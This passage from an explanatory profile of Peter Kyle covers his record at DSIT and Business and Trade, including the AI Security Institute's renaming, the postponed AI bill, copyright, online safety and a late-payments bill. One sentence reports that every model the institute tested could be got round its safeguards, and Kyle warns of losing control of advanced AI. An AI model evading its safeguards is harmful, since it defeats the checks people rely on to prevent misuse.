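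Kyle was less clear about whether the institute's job had changed. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the press release for the speech, he said that its work "won't change", but the release also said that it would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons committee that DSIT would deal with bias through other programmes.

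Sunak had set the institute up to study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, as The Independent reported in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Its remit therefore shrank, at least on paper. Its daily work may have changed less, since its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start.

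Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, feared that nobody would now take responsibility for harms such as bias, and that this would turn the public against AI. Khlaaf (2025), in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, worried instead that a body close to the defence establishment might approve unready systems after superficial checks, and wanted evaluators kept apart from "industry partnerships". Kyle had announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day. Bhatti, in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, complained that the institute was still too focused on risk and should have been promoting the use of AI.

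Others saw American influence in the renaming. Earlier that week Britain and the United States had refused to sign an international declaration on AI at a summit in Paris, and Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) treats the renaming as part of a turn away from safety and towards American priorities. The timing fits, but Kyle's speech does not read like a retreat from the gravest risks. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". He was thinking mainly of artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work. He kept loss of human control among the institute's subjects and reported that every model it had tested was vulnerable to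 attempts to get round its safeguards. The subjects he dropped were closer to those his own junior colleagues had wanted to prioritise in 2023.

Kyle was vaguer about how fast AI would advance. He had told Fraser that nobody building frontier models could say what their technology would be able to do in three months.

### The AI law that did not come

In July 2024 Kyle told Parliament that he would "shortly" consult on a law for the most powerful models. At the December hearing he said, as he had during the campaign, that the law would make the voluntary code binding without changing it. The law would also turn the institute into an arm's-length body, so that no minister, "including me", could meddle with it. He thought no politician could go on television and justify leaving such powerful technology to a voluntary code.

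In January the government promised the consultation again, for the spring. When Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September, there was no bill and the government had not published a consultation, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy*. Frontier companies continued to give the institute access to their models voluntarily.

Press reports mainly attributed the AI bill's delay to Donald Trump's return to the White House. Ministers put the bill back to the summer of 2025 because they feared a backlash from his administration, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* traces this account to anonymous Labour sources who spoke to the Guardian. In June the Guardian reported another reason, that Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" bill that also dealt with copyright, which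 meant waiting for the next session of Parliament. That was a big change from December, when he wanted a short law and warned against getting "bogged down".

### Copyright

In December 2024 the government opened a consultation on whether AI companies should need permission to train their models on copyrighted work. Its preferred option was to let them use any work they could lawfully access unless the owner had opted out. Musicians, authors and newspapers were furious because this would put the burden of protecting work on its creators.

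In the Commons in January, Dame Caroline Dinenage, a Conservative, asked why the government seemed to have decided before the consultation closed. Kyle replied that she did not understand "the idea of a consultation", and refused to choose between the creative industries and AI. He wanted "more licensing of copyrighted material, not less", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). An opt-out would have that effect only if many owners opted out and then sold licences to the companies they had shut out, since owners who did not opt out would have nothing to sell.

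The dispute moved to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was largely about other matters. Peers led by Beeban Kidron, a film director, repeatedly amended it to make AI companies disclose which works they had used, but the government used its Commons majority to remove the amendments each time. The bill passed in June 2025 without them, though ministers promised to report on the use of copyrighted work and on the economic effects of their options. By then they had stopped describing the opt-out as their preferred choice. The question was still unsettled when Kyle left DSIT.

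### Online safety and Nigel Farage

Kyle had a general rule for technology companies. It was their job "to make their products safe before they land in society", he told Fraser, and access to Britain's economy was a privilege rather than a right. He put it more vividly to the Commons committee: everything on the table in front of them, from the bottles to the pens, had to be proven safe before release, while online services did not. (Manufacturers must sell safe goods, but nobody has to certify a pen.)

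The closest thing he had to such a rule was the Online Safety Act, a 2023 law that requires online services to protect users from illegal and harmful content. He had not written it and was impatient with how long it was taking to come into force. He said Parliament could not rely on a "big bang every seven or eight years". In autumn 2024 he used a power under the Act to make companies prevent the sharing of intimate images without consent, as well as remove any that got through.

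The Act's main protections for children took effect on 25 July 2025. Websites with pornography, or with material encouraging suicide or self-harm, now had to check users' ages properly. Reform UK, Nigel Farage's party, promised to repeal the Act, arguing that it threatened free speech and that children could get round the checks with VPNs, software that disguises a user's location.

On 29 July Kyle told Sky News that Jimmy Savile, the television presenter and serial sex offender, would be committing his crimes online if he were alive, and that Farage was on the side of people like him. Farage called this disgusting and demanded an apology. Kyle refused and wrote on X that anyone who wanted to overturn the Act was "on the side of predators".

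It was fair to ask Reform how it would protect children without the Act. But many people with no sympathy for predators disliked having to show a website their face or passport, and Kyle's remark was no answer to their objection.

### The Alan Turing Institute

On 4 July 2025 Kyle wrote to the chair of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and told the institute to make defence and national security its priority. The institute is a charity that also worked on health and the environment. Kyle wanted new leaders with a background suited to this priority, and warned that the government might review the institute's long-term funding, worth £100 million over five years.

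The institute was already cutting projects and jobs, and many of its staff had lost confidence in its leaders. In August some staff complained to the Charity Commission, the regulator, that the institute was in danger of collapse if the government withdrew its funding. Kyle's department answered that he wanted the institute to deliver value for taxpayers. The institute's chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her resignation on 4 September, the day before Kyle changed jobs.

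In his letter, Kyle was telling an independent charity what to study and what sort of person should run it. However, a government is entitled to decide what it pays for, and the institute was already in trouble before he wrote.

### Was he too close to technology companies?

Kyle signed agreements with AI companies in 2025. Anthropic agreed in February to share ideas on using AI in public services and science. Under an agreement announced on 9 July, Google would help public bodies replace ageing computer systems and aim to train 100,000 public-sector workers by 2030. Later that month he signed a memorandum with OpenAI, which said it would explore investing in British data centres and share more technical information with the AI Security Institute.

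Kyle argued that the Google agreement would give the public sector more bargaining power. The public sector spent £21 billion a year on technology, but hundreds of police forces, hospitals and councils each negotiated alone with far larger companies. Some had signed contracts that locked up their data, and the price then rose every year. One government negotiating for all of them should get a better price, though it could also become more dependent on whichever company it chose.

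Critics thought he was listening to technology companies too much. He met Amazon and Meta on 9 July 2024, four days after taking office, according to a request quoted in DSIT's *Tech Industry meetings* (2025). In Labour's first six months he met technology companies 28 times, about 70 per cent more often than his predecessor, according to Guardian figures in City AM's *Peter Kyle hits back at claims Labour is too close*. Ministers and senior officials across the government had 161 such meetings. From January to March 2025 Kyle had 15 meetings with seven large American companies, up from ten in the previous quarter, and also travelled to San Francisco, according to Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister “too cosy” with Google and Amazon* (2025).

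Kyle answered at Google's own event in London on 9 July 2025. "To this crime, I plead guilty", he said of the 28 meetings, and he would not apologise because "that is the job". He added that he also met bereaved families, regulators and people from the creative industries. (He said that 28 meetings in six months was about two a week. It is about one.)

The number of meetings doesn't prove much. Two of Kyle's policies, the postponed AI law and the copyright opt-out, are more awkward for him because they suited the companies. Fear of Trump explains the postponement at least as well as lobbying does.

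Before the election, Hakluyt, a firm that advises large companies, had also paid for a trip Kyle made to Silicon Valley, and Public Digital, a consultancy that works for governments, had lent him one of its partners, Emily Middleton. Soon after the election she got a senior civil service job at DSIT without an open competition. The Conservatives called her appointment cronyism, while the government said it had followed the recruitment rules. In *Shaping a new digital centre of government*, Middleton (2024) describes leading the design of Kyle's digital centre. Kyle told the Commons committee in December that the centre needed skilled people who had never considered working for the government, and that some of them would have to be paid accordingly.

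### His ChatGPT queries

In January 2025 someone made a Freedom of Information request for Kyle's entire ChatGPT history. DSIT refused on 11 February, as its *Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) shows. The same day, it received a narrower request for what he had typed as Secretary of State and the replies. It released that material on 11 March in its *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025).

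New Scientist obtained records of Kyle's ChatGPT questions from DSIT. He had asked which podcasts would help him reach the widest audience, and what "quantum" and "digital inclusion" meant, according to The Independent's *Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice*. He had also asked why small British businesses were so slow to adopt AI. In December, he had told the Commons committee that businesses' slow take-up of digital technology was among the things he had "struggled with the most". DSIT said that he did not use ChatGPT as a substitute for officials' advice.

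Kyle has been open about using AI to help with his dyslexia. He told Fraser that when the spellchecker cannot identify a word he is trying to write in a text message, he says the word aloud to Siri, the assistant on his iPhone.

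## What did he do at Business and Trade, and why did he leave the government?

On 5 September 2025, Deputy Prime Minister Angela Rayner resigned because she had underpaid tax on a flat she had bought in Hove, Kyle's constituency. Starmer reshuffled the cabinet the same day and made Kyle Secretary of State for Business and Trade. The job came with the title of President of the Board of Trade, according to *The Rt Hon Peter Kyle MP*. Kyle replaced Jonathan Reynolds, who became chief whip, the minister who gets Labour MPs to vote with the government. Reynolds barely hid his dislike of that job, according to Jones (2026), in *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT*. He was Business Secretary again within a year.

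Kyle presented the move as a continuation of his previous work. In *Business Secretary Peter Kyle’s Speech at Labour Party Conference 2025*, delivered that month, he called his time among new technologies "eye opening" and said it would stay with him (Kyle, 2025).

Within days of the reshuffle, he visited Washington and Beijing. The Beijing visit restarted the Joint Economic and Trade Commission, a forum for British and Chinese ministers that had not met since 2018. He seems to have had such trips in mind when he told the conference that ministers had to "engage with people that don't believe what we believe", because British companies could not thrive without strong relationships abroad.

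### The Employment Rights Bill

Kyle opened the conference speech with a promise to "implement the Employment Rights Bill in full". The unions wanted reassurance because the bill had been Rayner's project, and in the reshuffle Starmer had also dismissed Justin Madders, the minister steering it through Parliament. The bill would restrict zero-hours contracts, under which an employer need not offer any work, and entitle workers to sick pay from their first day off sick. Its most disputed clause would have given people protection against unfair dismissal from their first day in a job instead of after two years. Employers said this would make it risky to hire anyone they were unsure about.

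On 11 November Kyle told MPs that he would deliver the bill in a way that was "true to our manifesto commitment", according to the Business and Trade Committee's *The Work of the Department for Business and Trade* (2025). Madders was by then a member of the committee, on which Kyle recalled having served for six years. On 27 November, after talks between unions and employers' groups, Kyle gave way on unfair dismissal and accepted the six-month wait that the House of Lords had repeatedly voted for.

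The manifesto had promised protection from unfair dismissal from day one, but the final Act requires six months' service, so Kyle did not implement the bill in full. He got it passed in December, though, and a longer fight with the Lords could have delayed the other new rights. Six months is much closer to what the unions wanted than to the previous two years, and the Act also removes the cap on compensation for unfair dismissal.

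Conservatives kept attacking the Act. In the Commons in May 2026, Gregory Stafford complained of 330 pages of new regulation that would cost the economy £1 billion, and said that youth unemployment in his constituency had risen by 28 per cent in a year. Kyle answered that his department was reducing the overall burden of regulation, and that he would not apologise to the Conservatives for giving workers new rights. He did not respond on youth unemployment, which he had once worked on for ACEVO and Working for Youth, though he could have pointed out that one constituency's figures are weak evidence of what caused the rise.

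### Growth, energy and steel

Kyle told the committee that Labour had inherited a "growth emergency". Alison Griffiths, a Conservative MP, replied that Britain had been the fastest-growing economy in the G7 when Labour took over. Both chose dates that suited their argument. Growth was strong in the first half of 2024, but it was 0.4 per cent in 2023, the last full year of Conservative government. Kyle later compared that figure with 1.4 per cent in Labour's first full year.

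His own measures included ending directors' reports for companies of all sizes and strategic reports for medium-sized ones, which he said would save businesses £230 million a year. He had called his first round of such reforms a "sugar rush" for business. Griffiths told him that the businesses she spoke to, many of them struggling with higher national insurance and business rates, would not describe it that way.

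Energy was a bigger problem for manufacturers. Labour MP Antonia Bance told Kyle that Nissan considered its Sunderland plant the most expensive in the world for energy. He had just increased the discount that the heaviest industrial users get on electricity network charges from 60 to 90 per cent, which he described as a £420 million investment. A second scheme would save more than 10,000 manufacturers up to £40 per megawatt hour from April 2027, but Bance feared that some foundries in her constituency could not wait that long. Kyle said he was trying to get the scheme "across the line" quickly, but he didn't bring the date forward.

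He was more willing to intervene when a particular company or industry was in trouble. In September 2025, after a cyberattack stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover, he announced a government guarantee for a £1.5 billion commercial loan to protect its suppliers. In the spring of 2026 he published a steel strategy that included up to £2.5 billion for modernisation and a goal of making half the steel used in Britain domestically. In a Commons speech on 18 May 2026, he defended the strategy and backed a bill that would let the government take British Steel into public ownership.

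The strategy included import restrictions. Tom Tugendhat, a Conservative, pointed out that these would help steelmakers at the expense of every company that buys steel. Kyle argued that without protection the public investment would go "straight down the drain", and said the measures covered only products that British mills also made. That limit reduces the cost to buyers but does not remove it, because such measures are meant to stop cheaper foreign steel from undercutting the domestic product.

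### The late payments bill

Small suppliers often wait months for large customers to pay them. Research for the government estimated that £26 billion is overdue at any one time and that late payment costs the economy almost £11 billion a year, according to Salvador (2026), in *UK late-payment bill would cap terms and strengthen suppliers' rights*. Kyle told the Commons that late payment was "forcing the closure of 38 businesses every single day". The government itself made the slightly weaker claim that poor payment practices *contribute* to 38 closures a day.

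His department announced its plans in March 2026, and Lord Leong introduced the Commercial Payments Bill in the House of Lords on 19 May. Ministers had previously called it the Small Business Protections (Late Payments) Bill. It would give private companies at most 60 days to pay for work under the contracts it covers, and public authorities 30. It would also ban retentions in construction, the sums a client holds back from a builder's payment. The Small Business Commissioner, an official who helps small firms with payment disputes, would gain powers to investigate large companies, rule on disputes and impose fines. The fines could reach millions of pounds, according to The Entrepreneurs Network's *Late Expectations*.

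A company that paid late would owe interest at 8 percentage points above the Bank of England's base rate. If the base rate were 4 per cent, the yearly rate would be 12 per cent. On a £10,000 invoice paid 30 days late, the interest would be:

£10,000 × 0.12 × 30 ÷ 365 = £98.63

Suppliers have been able to claim the 8-point rate for more than 20 years, but a contract can set a lower one, and the bill would restrict such terms. The 60-day limit may make more difference. At present, a supplier that has agreed to wait 120 days gets no interest if the customer pays on day 120, because the payment is not late. With a 60-day limit, the same payment would be 60 days late and the customer would owe £197.26 in interest.

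Paying late would then be an expensive form of credit for a large company that can borrow at well below 12 per cent. But the interest deters late payment only if the supplier claims it, and many small firms would rather lose £200 than annoy their biggest customer. A good deal therefore depends on the Commissioner, who could investigate without waiting for a supplier to sue.

Philip King, a former Commissioner, warned that the reforms could become a "car crash" without proper enforcement (Ingham, 2026, *£11bn late payment crackdown risks 'car crash', ex-tsar warns*). Lord Hunt of Wirral, a Conservative peer, thought their success would depend on resources, and Leong promised the Commissioner more. The Confederation of British Industry (CBI), which represents large employers, and the British Retail Consortium had concerns about the bill, while Liberal Democrat peers wanted a shorter limit.

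Kyle told the magazine Business Matters that 60 days was "a solid, reasonable outer limit for paying a small business", as quoted by Young (2026) in *Peter Kyle sacked, leaving SME late payment law without its champion*. Most large companies already pay faster than that. Their typical payment time fell from 35 days in 2018 to 32 in 2025, and the share of payments they made late fell from 25 to 15 per cent. Because the limit targets a minority of slow payers, it is easier for most companies to accept, but it will not speed up the typical payment.

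The bill Kyle had sponsored continued through Parliament after he left office on 20 July. The Lords finished examining it in committee the next day and kept the 60-day limit, according to BCIS's *Commercial Payments Bill* (2026). They completed the next stage on 15 September and scheduled a third reading for 20 October, after which the bill would still have to go through the Commons. In mid-November Emma Jones, the current Commissioner, still described the limit as a proposal in *Stop being your customer's bank* (O'Sullivan, 2026).

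### State stakes and a trillion-dollar company

In June 2026, just before London Tech Week, Kyle said the government would take larger stakes in fast-growing British companies. "You are going to start to see us take more risks," he told the Sunday Times (Koopman, 2026, *Peter Kyle vows state will take bigger stakes*). He wanted Britain to produce its first trillion-dollar company.

He argued that Britain is good at starting technology companies but bad at keeping them. The usual example is Arm, the Cambridge chip designer, which listed its shares in New York rather than London and was worth about $370 billion by that June. If the state invested alongside private shareholders, it could help companies grow at home and take a more active part in their development. Taxpayers would also share in any profits.

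Arm is an awkward example, though, because it did not leave for lack of money to grow. It was already one of Britain's most valuable technology companies when the Japanese group SoftBank bought it in 2016. SoftBank later chose New York for the listing. To block the sale, which Arm's other shareholders wanted, the government would have needed enough shares or legal powers. Kyle's policy was closer to that of a venture investor, who buys a small stake and hopes it grows.

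That week the government also announced a "concierge" service to guide selected companies through regulation and public procurement, and a scheme to refund visa costs for some of their foreign recruits. In a City AM column, *Instead of picking winners, Peter Kyle should get out of their way*, Bowles (2026) objected that ministers were choosing favourites. He argued that if regulation, access to finance and visas held back the selected companies, they held back every other company too, and the government should fix them for all.

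Bowles is right about the concierge service. If a company needs an official to guide it through the rules, that is evidence that the rules are too complicated, and its smaller competitors won't get the same help. The objection is weaker when applied to the government's stakes in companies, at least where private investors are risking their own money on the same company. But ministers would still be under pressure to put more money into a failing company they had praised in public, while a private fund can withdraw more quietly.

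### AI, jobs and technology companies

Kyle spoke more about using AI than about controlling it. He told the 2025 conference that trying to keep AI out of the economy would be like trying to "hold back the tide", but he thought government could shape the change and promised to "leave nobody behind". He listed new investments by Microsoft (£22 billion), Google (£5 billion), CoreWeave (£1.5 billion) and Salesforce (£1.4 billion), and said the companies were coming "because of a Labour Government", but did not say how many jobs any of the investments would create.

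In the Commons debate of May 2026, Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, quoted Stephen Hawking's warning that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and asked why the government believed deregulating AI would help growth. Kyle accused him of wanting to "turn the clock back". He said the world was "awash with AI technology" and the government was training 7.5 million people, including a million students, to take advantage of it while protecting people from the harm it might do.

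Training may help people keep their jobs, but it did not answer a question about extinction. Fifteen months earlier, in Munich, Kyle had said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. He was no longer the minister responsible for frontier AI, which may explain why he chose a safer subject. He did not mention the binding law he had once promised.

He had also defended a lighter approach to competition. At the November hearing Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat, complained that the Competition and Markets Authority was running only four independent investigations and that the government had replaced its chair with a former head of Amazon UK. Kyle replied that no technology company he met thought British regulators intervened too little, and some thought they intervened too much. He took this as evidence that the government was "not scared of intervening", but it is weak evidence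 because companies rarely ask a regulator to investigate them more.

### Out of the cabinet

Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer as Prime Minister on 20 July 2026 and appointed a new cabinet that day. Young wrote that Burnham "sacked" Kyle, the third cabinet minister to go that afternoon after Steve Reed and David Lammy. *Hove MP leaves cabinet as Burnham becomes Prime Minister* (Brighton and Hove News, 2026) reported that Kyle said he was stepping down. The same article quoted the Press Association news agency as saying Burnham had "purged the cabinet of loyalists" to Starmer. Rachel Reeves also lost her job as Chancellor.

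The two accounts are easy to reconcile, because prime ministers often let a minister they have decided to remove announce the departure. Kyle, who had been at the department for ten months, left within hours of several colleagues who were close to Starmer. Burnham probably removed him, and probably because of his connection to Starmer rather than any failure at the department.

Reynolds returned that evening to a bigger job. Burnham abolished DSIT and moved most of its work into a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, so Reynolds now ran much of what Kyle had run in two separate posts. The Financial Times had reported that other parts of DSIT would go to the culture department, and that oversight of AI in the public sector would pass to the cabinet secretary, the country's most senior civil servant. That would leave no minister in charge of public-sector AI, which had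 been a priority for Kyle.

Burnham thought a single large department would do more to rebuild British industry, but technology companies were dismayed. The heads of techUK and the Startup Coalition called the plan "the wrong change at the wrong time", and Matt Clifford, who had written the AI action plan for Kyle, said a reorganisation would waste senior officials' time at a "critical moment". Two days after the change, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported that peers were pressing the new government to explain its funding and strategy for AI and science.

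The AI Security Institute continued after its parent department ended. On 29 November it wrote to Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development (quoted in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs the next day and called for "a new conversation about AI". By then Kyle, who had given the institute its present name, was a backbencher again, still representing Hove and Portslade.
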